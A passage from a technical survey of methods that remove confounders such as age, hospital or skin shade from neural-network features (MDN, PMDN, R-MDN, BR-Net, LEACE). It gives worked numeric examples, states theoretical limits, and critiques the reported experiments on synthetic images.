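| Image | x | y and f | Residual, regressing on x alone | Result with y in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
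| 1 | −1 | −1 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −4/3 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

Regressing on x alone gives β = xᵀf / xᵀx = 2/6 = 1/3, so the layer subtracts x/3. Among the images with label 1, the residual is 4/3 where x is −1 and 2/3 where x is 1. The correction has therefore added information about x that the original feature did not contain within a label. The damage grows with the correlation between x and y, which is 1/3 here. If the correlation were 0.9, the feature would shrink from ±1 to ±0.1 in images where x and y agree.

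Lu and colleagues therefore add the label to the regression,

f = xβ_x + yβ_y + r

and subtract only xβ_x. For the six images, least squares requires 6β_x + 2β_y = 2 and 2β_x + 6β_y = 6, so β_x = 0 and β_y = 1. The layer subtracts nothing and the feature stays intact. It still removes real contamination. If the feature were y + 2x, the same regression would give β_x = 2, and subtracting 2x would recover y. MDN needs the label only to estimate the coefficients, so at test time it drops β_y and uses β_x alone.

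When the regression includes the label, MDN, like CF-Net, is meant to make features independent of the metadata within each label, but it uses a single metadata coefficient for all labels. Suppose a feature rises by 1 per decade of age in controls and by 3 in patients, and the two groups are the same size and have the same spread of ages. The shared coefficient is 2, so the corrected feature falls by 1 per decade in controls and rises by 1 in patients. Fitting on controls alone, as Dukart and colleagues did, would remove the age trend in controls but leave a rise of 2 per decade in patients.

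### Why small batches break MDN

The formulas above use all N training images, but each training step uses only a batch of M. Lu and colleagues split the calculation accordingly. The matrix XᵀX depends only on the metadata, which don't change during training, so they compute its inverse once from the whole training set. Only the sum of the products x_i f_i involves the features, and they estimate it from the batch:

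β̂ = (N/M) (XᵀX)⁻¹ Σ x_i f_i

The factor N/M scales the sum from the batch up to the full dataset.

At test time there may be only one image, which is too few for a regression. MDN therefore keeps a running average of the coefficients during training,

β_run ← ηβ̂ + (1 − η)β_run

and uses the final value from then on. If η is 0.1 and the stored value is 2, a batch estimate of 6 raises it only to 2.4.

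During training itself, the batch estimates can be erratic. Suppose that the four images from the two hospitals are the whole training set and that each batch contains two of them. N/M is 2 and XᵀX is 4, so β̂ is half the sum of the products:

| Images in the batch | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |

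The estimate averages 2 over all six possible batches, which is the correct value, but the layer corrects each batch with that batch's own estimate. Images 1 and 2 should become 3 and 5, but they become −1 and 1 when they are in a batch together. The precomputed inverse is only right for a batch with the same mix of metadata as the training set, which a batch from a single hospital doesn't have.

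Adding metadata variables makes the estimates worse. In an experiment on videos, Lu and colleagues used 50 columns for the scene and batches of 256, so each batch had about five videos per scene if the scenes are equally common. They suggest pooling statistics from several batches. On their own computer-generated images, MDN removed far more of the metadata's influence with batches of 1,000 or 2,000 than with batches of 200. Batches that large are often impossible in medicine because three-dimensional scans take up so much memory.

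### PMDN: learning the coefficients by gradient descent

Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, could fit at most 240 brain scans in a batch. They replaced MDN's formula for β with ordinary training. An MDN layer, they observe, puts one minimisation inside another. The network's weights W minimise the prediction error L, which depends on the corrected features, while β has to minimise the regression's squared error:

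min over W: L(f − Xβ*, y), where β* minimises ‖f − Xβ‖²

Their penalty method, PMDN, combines the two in one objective:

min over β and W: L(f − Xβ, y) + λ‖f − Xβ‖²

In practice, the algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. With the network's weights fixed, it changes β slightly to reduce ‖f − Xβ‖².
2. With β fixed, it changes the network's weights slightly to reduce L.

Keeping the updates separate prevents two problems. If the squared error also influenced the network's weights, the network could reduce it by making the features easier to predict from the metadata, which is the opposite of the aim. And if L also influenced β, the layer could learn to add metadata to the features wherever that helped predict the label.

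Suppose β is already 2 in the hospital example and the next batch contains images 1 and 2. MDN would use a coefficient of −2 for that batch. A PMDN update with a step size of 0.1 on the average squared error moves β only to 1.2, and batches from the other hospital will move it back up. The coefficient therefore depends on many batches, whatever their size.

The disadvantage is that β stays fixed while the network's weights change. The network can therefore add some of the metadata to the features, and the later layers receive it until β catches up. An adversarial head has the same problem when the extractor changes faster than the head can learn.

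Vento and colleagues also standardise each image's features before the PMDN layer to stabilise training. They say that giving the two updates separate learning rates makes the method independent of λ. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* reports that the penalty weight is very hard to tune and that results vary widely between runs. Even if λ drops out, users still have to choose the two learning rates, whose ratio determines how closely β follows the features.

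### R-MDN: updating the regression image by image

R-MDN, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, returns to exact regression but updates the solution as images arrive. It uses an established method called recursive least squares, which stores the current β and the matrix C = (XᵀX)⁻¹ for the images so far. For a new image with metadata x and feature value f, it computes

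e = f − xᵀβ

k = Cx / (1 + xᵀCx)

β ← β + ke

C ← C − kxᵀC

Here e is the error that the old coefficients make on the new image, and the *gain* k determines how far β moves in response. The last line is the Sherman-Morrison formula, which updates the inverse when X gains a row, without inverting the whole matrix again.

Starting from β = 0 and C = 100, the four hospital images give these values:

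| Image | x | f | Error e | Gain k | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.990 | −0.99 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 2.01 | −0.498 | −1.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 6.99 | 0.332 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 6.67 | 0.249 | 1.995 |

The final value differs slightly from 2 only because the starting value of C is arbitrary. The paper tested starting values including 10, 100 and 1,000, and the estimates quickly approached the ordinary least-squares solution each time. The gain shrinks as images accumulate, so a batch from a single hospital affects β less and less.

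R-MDN updates on a whole batch using the Woodbury formula, a generalisation of Sherman-Morrison that adds several rows at once. The formula inverts a matrix with one row per image in the batch, which takes computing time that grows with the cube of the batch size, so the method suits small batches best. It needs very little memory, storing 352 numbers for 84 features when the columns are age, sex, the label and an intercept.

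R-MDN's weak point is that the network's features keep changing during training, so the stored β still reflects features that earlier versions of the network computed for earlier images. Correcting this would require running all those images through the network again. The paper treats the stored sums as an estimate and supports this with experiments rather than a proof.

R-MDN is mainly for continual learning, in which data arrive in stages, as when patients in a long study return each year. MDN can't easily handle this because it needs the metadata of the whole training set in advance. R-MDN also works in *vision transformers*, networks that cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. According to the paper, statistics over a whole batch are awkward to compute in transformers because they process the batch's images in parallel, but R-MDN can treat each image individually.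 Vento and colleagues say that PMDN suits transformers too, but they tested it only in convolutional networks.

The best position for the layer varies. In a transformer that classified skin lesions, a single R-MDN layer near the output worked better than one in every block. In a small convolutional network, the best compromise was a layer after every convolution and another near the output.

### What a linear correction leaves behind

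MDN, PMDN and R-MDN remove only linear dependence. For the three people aged 40, 50 and 60 with feature values of 1, 0 and 1, the regression coefficient for age is zero, so the layer subtracts nothing. Chyzhyk and colleagues mention adding powers of the confounder to the regression, and the square of age would be enough here. They also warn that a more flexible regression explains more of the data by chance and may remove some signal. A regression with as many independent columns as people would remove the entire feature.

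*Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2024) shows that a later step in the network can bring linear dependence back after the correction. Most networks contain ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose that the residuals are −3 and 3 at one hospital and −1 and 1 at the other. Both pairs average zero, so the regression has nothing left to remove. After a ReLU they become 0 and 3 at the first hospital and 0 and 1 at the second, so the averages, 1.5 and 0.5, again differ between hospitals.

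Rügamer and colleagues measured this effect on chest X-rays. They used features from an existing network to predict fluid around the lungs, then tested how strongly the patient's age, sex and race influenced the predicted probabilities. The coefficient for age was 2.24 without a correction and 0.45 after ordinary regression. It fell to −0.01 with their own method, which requires the probabilities, rather than the features, to be uncorrelated with the metadata, though they note that this doesn't guarantee independence. The 0.45 comes from a single linear correction to fixed features, so a network trained with MDN layers might do better or worse.

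Lu and colleagues suggest that several MDN layers in a row may gradually remove nonlinear effects. In the ReLU example, a second layer could equalise the averages of 1.5 and 0.5. This would explain why their networks with more MDN layers did better on generated images, but no particular number of layers is guaranteed to remove the dependence.

Subtraction can also add information about the metadata, an effect that Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) call *Confound-leakage*. For example, a feature that is always 0 or 1 and is unrelated to the hospital might by chance get a regression coefficient of 0.01. With the hospitals coded −1 and 1, the corrected feature is 0.01 or 1.01 at the first hospital and −0.01 or 0.99 at the second. A nonlinear classifier can use these small differences to identify the hospital every time.

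In one demonstration, Hamdan and colleagues used a decision tree to predict whether a bank's customers would open a deposit account. As an extreme test, they treated the answer itself as the confounder and regressed it out of the features. This should have made the predictions worse, but the tree's score rose from 0.75 to 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they first shuffled the features to remove any information, the score still rose from 0.48 to 0.99. A small neural network improved on seven of ten datasets after the same treatment.

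These tests used fixed tables of measurements, not layers inside a network. But a ReLU outputs exactly zero for many images, and an MDN layer placed directly after it turns each zero into −xβ, which could reveal the metadata in the same way. Some of the MDN layers in Vento and colleagues' brain-scan experiments directly followed a ReLU.

Regressing out confounds can raise accuracy by removing irrelevant variation, as it probably did for Dukart and colleagues, so an unexpected gain is not enough to diagnose leakage. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) found that predictions improved after regressing out sex, age and education, and concluded that information about them had leaked, but the differences were small. The shuffling test can distinguish leakage from the removal of irrelevant variation, because shuffled features have no hidden signal to uncover.

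Inaccurate records are another reason some of the attribute remains. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, point out that regressing out a noisy stand-in for a variable leaves a noisy version of the variable. In one of their examples, the stand-in has a correlation of 0.7 with the variable, so regression removes only 49 percent of the variable's variance. If skin shade ratings were this unreliable, a feature that encoded the true shade perfectly would keep about half its variance.

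### The need for metadata at test time

Unlike CF-Net, a network with an MDN layer needs the metadata of every new image it classifies, because the layer computes f − xβ.

An error in the records therefore affects the result. With β = 2, an image with a feature value of 5 gets a corrected value of 7 if x is recorded as −1 and 3 if x is recorded as 1. Skipping the subtraction when the record is missing is unsafe because the classifying head was trained on corrected features. When the metadata are yes-or-no columns for the hospital, there is also no coefficient for a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

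*LEACE* (2023), a linear correction tested mainly on language models, doesn't have this requirement. It uses the training data to compute a fixed linear transformation that removes all covariance between the features and an attribute, and after that it needs only the features. However, it may have to remove more than MDN does. If the only feature were the one from the four hospital images, LEACE would have to replace every value with the average, 4, because f alone doesn't show whether a value is high for one hospital or low for the other. MDN uses x to keep the differences within each hospital. The loss is smaller in a network with many features, because for an attribute with two values LEACE removes only one direction from the feature space.

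## What has been proved about attribute removal

BR-Net pushes the covariance between the attribute and the adversarial head's prediction towards zero, and MDN does the same for the metadata and each feature. Covariance is correlation before dividing by the standard deviations, so it is zero whenever the correlation is. How much information about the attribute can remain in the features depends on which functions of the features and the attribute have zero covariance.

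### BR-Net's theorem

An attribute b is mean independent of the features F if its average is the same whatever the features are, E[b | F] = E[b]. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* proves that this holds exactly when

Cov(b, φ(F)) = 0 for every function φ

Here φ(F) is any function of the features that a head could compute. For one direction of the proof, if the average of the attribute b is the same for every feature value, then E[b φ(F)] = E[b] E[φ(F)], so the covariance of b and φ(F) is zero.

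The proof of the other direction needs only one function, the best guess g(F) = E[b | F], which is the average attribute among images with the same features.

1. Averaging first over images with the same features gives E[b g(F)] = E[g(F)²].
2. The average of g(F) over all images is E[b].
3. Therefore Cov(b, g(F)) = E[g(F)²] − E[g(F)]², which is the variance of g(F).
4. If the covariance is zero for every function, it is zero for g. Then g(F) has no variance, so it is the same for all images, and b is mean independent of F.

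Suppose four people are aged 40, 50, 60 and 70, and a feature is 0 for the younger two and 1 for the older two. The best guess of age from this feature is 45 when the feature is 0 and 65 when it is 1. The guess's covariance with age and its variance are both 100.

*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a single feature, this best guess correlates more strongly with the attribute than any other function of the feature, except rescaled versions of it. Its squared correlation with the attribute is the variance of g(F) divided by the variance of b, or 100/125 = 0.8 in the example. This formula helps in judging a small correlation that remains after training. Ages in the HIV study's control group had a standard deviation of 17 years. If the best possible head reached a squared correlation of only 0.04, the average age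 would still vary across feature values with a standard deviation of 3.4 years.

The best guess also minimises the squared error. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) shows that even an optimal adversary with squared error enforces only mean independence. With ideal heads, BR-Net and the squared-error method therefore have the same objective, and BR-Net's only advantage is more stable training.

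### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers every function of the features over a whole population, whereas BR-Net trains one head on batches of images.

The head must be able to represent the best guess. Suppose two features are each −1 or 1, and people are over fifty exactly when the two agree. A linear head detects no relationship with age, because neither feature alone is related to it, but a head that multiplies the features identifies every person's age group. BR-Net's head has a nonlinear hidden layer and could learn this product. The paper makes the stronger assumption that the head can approximate any function.

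Training must also find the best guess, a condition that resembles the one Kim and colleagues state for their own head.

Finally, the theorem needs unlimited data. In a finite training set, as in a single batch, some function of the features can usually reproduce every age by chance, so zero covariance with every function cannot be achieved. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) restricts the adversary to smooth functions for this reason. But the more a designer restricts the head to avoid memorising, the more likely it is to miss a real relation, so the assumptions about capacity and data are hard to satisfy together.

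### Binary predictions and skin shade

The BR-Net paper also claims that if b is mean independent of the features and the classifier has only two possible outputs, the classifier's prediction ŷ is fully independent of b. The argument is that E[ŷ | b] = E[ŷ], and that the average of a variable coded 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1.

That argument has mean independence the wrong way round. The theorem gives E[b | ŷ] = E[b], and the paper needs E[ŷ | b] = E[ŷ]. The two are not equivalent. Let the attribute be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the prediction be 1 only when the attribute is 0:

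| Attribute | Prediction |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

The attribute averages 0 whether the prediction is 1 or 0, so it is mean independent of the prediction even though it completely determines the prediction.

The claim does hold for an attribute with two values. If b is coded 0 or 1, then E[b | F] is the probability that b is 1 given the features F. If that probability is the same whatever the features are, the features are independent of the attribute, and so is any prediction a classifier makes from them. The claim also holds for an attribute with several values if each value is coded with its own 0-or-1 variable.

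Skin shade in the Gender Shades photographs has six values, from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest), on the Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use. BR-Net treats the type as a single number. Let w_k be the share of people with shade k, p_k the share of them whom the classifier labels female, and m the average shade. Mean independence from the prediction then requires only

Σ_k w_k (k − m) p_k = 0

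Full independence requires all six values of p_k to be equal, which takes five equations instead of one. If the shades are equally common, a classifier could label as female 70 percent of people with skin types 1 and 6 and 40 percent of everyone else, and still meet the condition. The theorem therefore rules out a steady rise or fall from the lightest shade to the darkest, but not a difference between the extremes and the middle. It also does not guarantee equal accuracy across shades.

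The result also depends on the numbers assigned to the shades. Fitzpatrick types are ranks, so the gaps between them need not be equal. If type 6 were coded as 10, the classifier in the example would no longer pass. Using six yes-or-no variables, one for each type, would avoid both problems. So would the mutual-information target of Kim and colleagues, at least with an ideal head.

### Transforming the attribute as well

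For a continuous attribute such as age, the remedy is to transform both the features F and the attribute b, as Reimers and colleagues do in their partial-correlation loss. Sadeghi and colleagues build on the fact that F and b are independent if and only if Cov(φ(F), ψ(b)) = 0 for every pair of functions φ and ψ. The *maximal correlation* is the largest correlation that any such pair can reach, and it is zero only under independence, as *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) notes. Grari and colleagues estimate it with two adversarial networks, one for the features and one for the attribute.

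They also built an example to show what a one-sided adversary misses. The attribute follows a normal distribution, and a single feature gives its square but not its sign, so the maximal correlation is 1. If the attribute's mean is zero, positive and negative values cancel out, and the output of a head trained to predict the attribute has zero correlation with it. If the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, the best head's correlation is between 0.07 and 0.14 by their formula.

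Zero covariance thus has four possible meanings:

| | Attribute as recorded | Every function of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Features as they are** | No linear relation (MDN's goal) | Each feature has the same average at every attribute value |
| **Every function of the features** | The attribute has the same average at every feature value (BR-Net's goal) | Full independence |

For an attribute with two values, the columns are equivalent, because every function of such an attribute is linear.

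### What linear correction guarantees

MDN's basic guarantee is that the residual from an exact least-squares fit on the full dataset is perpendicular to every metadata column. If X includes an intercept, the residual also has zero covariance with each column. MDN's batch estimates only approximate this fit.

The guarantee does not cover curved relations, such as the one in the example of three people aged 40, 50 and 60. More generally, let x be an attribute with mean zero, and let f = x². The coefficient from regressing f on x is E[x³] / E[x²], which is zero if the distribution of x is symmetric, so the layer removes none of the relation. BR-Net's criterion does not detect the relation either, because with that symmetry x averages zero at every value of f.

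*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* proposes correction at several layers to handle nonlinear confounding. This may remove some nonlinear relations, but not the dependence of x² on x. Anything later layers compute from x² is the same for x and −x, so it also has zero covariance with x when x is distributed symmetrically about zero, however many correction layers the network has.

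In other cases BR-Net's goal is stricter than MDN's. In the earlier example, with residuals of −3 and 3 at one hospital and −1 and 1 at the other, MDN has nothing left to subtract, but a head that uses only the size of the residuals can identify the hospital every time.

*LEACE* gives the most complete account of what linear erasure achieves. It proves that no linear classifier can predict a person's group better than a constant guess, under any convex loss (such as squared error or cross-entropy), if and only if every group has the same average features. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, replacing each of a linear classifier's outputs with the average output for that person's group can't increase the average loss. A linear classifier's average output for a group is its output at the group's average features, which are the same for all groups. The replacement is therefore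 a constant guess that does at least as well as the original classifier.

The method rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the directions that covary with the attribute, and reverses the rescaling. Among linear corrections that remove this covariance and use only the features, it makes the smallest average squared change to them. If the attribute is also known for every image, the best correction is the residual from an ordinary regression of the features on the attribute, plus a constant. MDN computes this when the label is not in the regression.

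These results are exact only for the data used to fit the correction. He, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, on new data, the squared difference remaining between the group averages grows with the ratio of features to fitting images. They also found that nonlinear classifiers could often recover the attribute after LEACE.

Akbari and colleagues explain that applying a fixed nonlinear transformation and then a linear correction blocks linear classifiers that use the transformed features, but an adversary may still recover the attribute by applying another nonlinear function to the result. Guarding against every function an adversary might apply after the correction has no closed-form solution, so Akbari and colleagues approach the problem in small steps.

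### The price of full independence

Even a method that achieved full independence would be limited in accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a binary prediction is independent of group membership, the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their *base rates*, the share of each group whose true label is positive.

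Suppose the base rates are 0.3 and 0.5, so that 30 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other are truly positive. Independence means that the classifier labels the same share t of each group positive. Its error rate is therefore at least |0.3 − t| in the first group and |0.5 − t| in the second. These bounds sum to at least 0.2 for any t, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.1 or more. A classifier reaches the minimum sum of 0.2 if its only errors are missing two fifths of the positive cases in the second group.

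The limit gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If the second group made up a tenth of the population, this classifier's overall error would be only 2 percent. In the invented cohort, where the base rates are 75 and 33 percent, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 42 percent.

The limit is weaker when predictions are only approximately independent of the attribute. If the shares of the two groups that the classifier labels positive differ by Δ, the groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference in base rates minus Δ. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a Δ of 0.05, the minimum sum is 0.15.

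Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the task of predicting from US census records which adults earned at least $50,000 a year. In those records, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earned that much, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

| Adversarial weight | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in positive predictions | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.115 |
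| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.112 |

They read the rising error as confirmation of their theory. But the uncorrected network's errors already summed to more than 0.197, so the theorem did not require any increase. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 0.065 to the summed error and brought the positive predictions only 0.004 closer. That increase seems to come more from excessive adversarial training than from any error that independence requires.

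Zhao and Gordon also prove a more favourable result, that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of the label noise, the difference between the groups' feature distributions, and the difference between the best decision rules for each group. Removing the attribute from the features reduces the second of these. But the sum is never smaller than the difference in base rates, so the result can guarantee nearly equal error rates only if the base rates are nearly equal. In the census test, the difference in error rates hardly changed.

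### Why conditional independence escapes the limit

Requiring independence only within each label never rules out a perfect classifier, whereas requiring full independence can. The proof above does not apply, because the classifier no longer has to give positive labels to the same share of each group.

Suppose a classifier detects 90 percent of positive cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of negative cases in both groups. If the groups' base rates are 30 and 50 percent, it labels 34 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second positive. This 16-point gap is the 20-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.9 − 0.1. As the classifier improves, the gap approaches 20 points and the minimum error approaches zero. Equal error rates are compatible with a perfect classifier, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out.

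This supports training CF-Net's adversarial head within one class. BR-Net's theorem applies within that class just as it does overall, so it still gives only mean independence for an attribute with more than two values.

He and colleagues show that the two goals are not merely different. For a label and an attribute with two values each, the covariance between a feature and the attribute splits into two parts:

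Cov(F, b) = (average covariance within the labels) + q(1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀) × (ρ₁ − ρ₀)

where q is the share of people with label 1, μ₁ and μ₀ are the feature's averages for the two labels, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of people with the attribute. If the feature's average differs between labels and the attribute is more common in one of them, the last term is not zero. Making the total zero then requires a covariance within at least one label. No correction can remove the linear relation both overall and within every label unless it also removes the features' linear information about the label. This is why regressing on the metadata alone, in the earlier example of six images, introduced a relation with the metadata within each label.

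A feature can be independent of the attribute overall but depend on it within each label, even when the label and attribute are unrelated. In an example from He et al., the label and attribute are separate coin flips, and the feature is 1 when they differ. The feature alone gives no information about the attribute, but the feature and label together determine it exactly.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the average features of the attribute groups within each label. Fitting it requires both the label and the attribute, but applying it requires only the features. It deliberately leaves the overall covariance between features and attribute that comes from the link between attribute and label. Like LEACE, it offers no guarantee against nonlinear classifiers.

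### How much information can survive

Two other recent results concern everything an image contains, instead of one label. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what features Z can retain about the original data X if they are fully independent of an attribute A:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely images, four from each of two hospitals. Identifying an image takes 3 bits, and the hospital accounts for 1 of them, so features that reveal nothing about the hospital can retain at most 2. They can reach this limit if each image from one hospital is paired with an image from the other and both get the same feature value. The proof assumes a finite set of possible inputs, each occurring in only one group. On some datasets, no method can reach the limit. The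 limit also applies to the total amount of information, regardless of its use, so features could retain 2 bits and still lose the diagnosis.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which features reach the limit. Their method trains an encoder to produce the features and a decoder to reconstruct the original data from the features and the attribute. If the reconstruction is perfect and the features are independent of the attribute, the features retain everything except the attribute. The theorem assumes both conditions, and Simai and colleagues state that they don't prove that training reaches either, so the theorem doesn't show that training removes the attribute.

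They also assume that the attribute is independent of everything else in the data. This could hold for skin shade and sex in a balanced set of photographs. It fails in the HIV cohort, because the features should keep signs of the disease, and those signs are related to age.

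## Experiments on computer-generated images and coloured digits

The papers on BR-Net, MDN, PMDN and R-MDN all start with experiments on nearly the same computer-generated images. For these images, one can calculate how accurate a classifier could be without using the unwanted attribute. Ehsan Adeli, Qingyu Zhao and Kilian Pohl co-wrote all four papers, so the experiments are not independent replications.

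### The images and their two limits

The network has to tell apart two groups of images, each 32 by 32 pixels with a few blurred spots called Gaussian blobs. The blobs at the upper left and lower right share a brightness A, which is the true cue. The blob at the lower left has a brightness B, which is the confounder. The program draws both A and B at random, between 1 and 4 for group 1 and between 3 and 6 for group 2.

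A network that uses only A has to guess on the one-third of images where A is between 3 and 4, so its accuracy cannot exceed 83.3 percent, the *unbiased limit*.

A network that also uses B has to guess only when both numbers fall between 3 and 4. This happens in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the images, so the error falls to 1/18 and the limit rises to 94.4 percent.

One rule that reaches 94.4 percent accuracy is to choose group 2 whenever A + B is more than 7. If B had no connection with the group, this rule's accuracy would fall to 72.2 percent, while a rule based on A alone would stay at 83.3 percent. If the lower-left blob were missing, B would be 0 and the sum could never exceed 6, so the rule would put every image in group 1 and be right half the time.

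### MDN with large and small batches

Lu and colleagues generated 1,000 images per group and trained a small network on them 100 times at each of three batch sizes. They put MDN layers either after the first fully connected layer only (MDN-FC) or after the convolutional layers as well (MDN-Conv). The table gives average accuracy, followed by the dcor² between features and B, which they measured within each group and then averaged.

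| Network | Batches of 200 | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1%, 0.399 | 94.1%, 0.464 | 94.1%, 0.479 |
| Batch normalisation | 93.2%, 0.331 | 93.5%, 0.289 | 93.6%, 0.273 |
| MDN-FC | 90.7%, 0.189 | 86.7%, 0.043 | 82.4%, 0.028 |
| MDN-Conv | 89.5%, 0.181 | 82.8%, 0.017 | 83.4%, 0.003 |

The standard network came within half a point of the limit for using both cues. Batch normalisation, a common layer that standardises features without using metadata, made little difference. With batches of 2,000, MDN-Conv matched the unbiased limit. A damaged network that still used B could get the same score by accident, but a dcor² of 0.003 makes that unlikely.

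However, the training set has only 2,000 images, so a batch of 2,000 is the whole set. MDN then computes an exact regression instead of estimating coefficients from a small sample. With batches of 200, MDN-Conv scored 6.2 points above the unbiased limit, so it kept more than half of the 11.1-point advantage that B offers.

The extra layers also made accuracy more consistent between runs. At the largest batch size, the 95 percent confidence interval was ±1.2 points for MDN-FC and ±0.1 for MDN-Conv. With 100 runs, these intervals imply standard deviations of about 6 points for MDN-FC and half a point for MDN-Conv.

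### PMDN and R-MDN on the same images

Vento and colleagues repeated the experiment with PMDN and reported consistent accuracy and dcor² across batch sizes. They took the results for MDN and the other networks from the earlier paper instead of retraining those networks. Because PMDN also includes a standardisation step, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the coefficients by gradient descent.

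*Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* compared all three regression methods on 2,048 new images, again with 100 runs per setting. The table shows how far the average accuracy was from 83.3 percent, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Method | Batch of 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.49 ± 0.04 | 10.49 ± 0.03 | 10.50 ± 0.02 | 10.52 ± 0.02 | 10.55 ± 0.03 |
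| MDN | 8.13 ± 1.20 | 4.93 ± 0.42 | 3.21 ± 0.53 | 0.52 ± 0.34 | 0.95 ± 0.34 |
| PMDN | 4.65 ± 0.45 | 3.49 ± 0.37 | 1.85 ± 1.15 | 0.23 ± 1.36 | 1.58 ± 1.98 |
| R-MDN | 0.28 ± 0.41 | 0.04 ± 0.21 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 1.19 ± 0.22 | 0.19 ± 0.30 |

PMDN looks much less stable here than in its own paper. At a batch size of 256, its average was only 0.23 points from the limit, but the interval implies a standard deviation of about 7 points between runs. At 1,024, it implies about 10 points. A single PMDN network could easily give a result far from the average.

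With batches of two, MDN's features depended more strongly on the confounder B than the standard network's did. The dcor² between features and B was 0.977 in group 1 and 0.999 in group 2, against about 0.4 for the standard network. A likely reason is the factor N/M in MDN's formula, which is 1,024 when a batch contains two of 2,048 images. The estimated coefficients then vary greatly, and subtracting such a large multiple of B leaves features that consist almost entirely of B.

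R-MDN was clearly better than MDN in batches of up to 64. The paper concludes that MDN works only with large batches such as 1,024, but in its results MDN was closer to the limit than R-MDN at 256. MDN's result at 256 also conflicts with the original MDN experiment, where batches of 200 left accuracy 6.2 points too high. The image sets were almost the same size, so some training detail besides batch size must also matter.

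### BR-Net and the 90 percent limit

BR-Net's experiment came first and is harder to interpret. It used 512 images per group, with the same ranges for A and B and a little random noise in the pixels. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* reports training accuracies of about 95 percent for the standard network and 90 percent for BR-Net. The paper gives 90 percent as the highest accuracy possible without B and treats BR-Net's score as a success.

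For the stated ranges, however, the limit is 83.3 percent. The 2019 preprint by Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, *Bias-Resilient Neural Network*, gives the same ranges and the same 90 percent, and neither version shows the calculation. Lu and colleagues later gave 83.33 percent for these ranges without mentioning the earlier figure, and the R-MDN paper derives the 83.33 percent. Lu and colleagues also published a notebook for generating MDN's images, but it doesn't explain the 90 percent in the BR-Net paper.

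The 90 percent may be an arithmetic mistake. The overlap from 3 to 4 contains a third of the images, because images from both groups fall in it. But it covers only a fifth of the whole span from 1 to 6, and guessing on a fifth of the images would give an error of 10 percent.

Alternatively, the program may have used different ranges from those in the paper. The 90 percent figure would then be correct only if the overlap contained a fifth of each group. In that case, a network using both cues could reach 98 percent, and the standard network would probably have scored above 95. Its actual score instead fits the stated ranges, for which the limit with both cues is 94.4 percent.

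If the ranges are as stated, BR-Net scored nearly 7 points too high and kept about 60 percent of the advantage from using B. Chance can't easily explain this, since with 1,024 images the accuracy of a rule based on A alone would have a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points. Memorising some of the training images could also raise the score, but the standard network barely exceeded its own limit, which suggests it memorised little.

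The accuracy doesn't distinguish BR-Net from the other methods either. An adversarial head with squared error and a method that penalised the correlation between B and the classifier's output also scored close to 90 percent. The case for BR-Net therefore depends on dcor², which fell sharply during its training but was unstable with squared error. This fall is good evidence that BR-Net weakened the link with B, but features with no information about B could not produce 90 percent accuracy, except through memorisation.

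There is also a problem with the target. The paper describes training on the whole set and, unlike in the HIV study, doesn't mention restricting the adversarial head to one group. Yet B averages 2.5 in group 1 and 4.5 in group 2, so even a perfect measurement of A is related to B across the whole set. Full independence would cost much more accuracy than ignoring B:

1. Every image with B below 3 belongs to group 1, and every image with B above 4 belongs to group 2. Together they make up two thirds of the set, half from each group.
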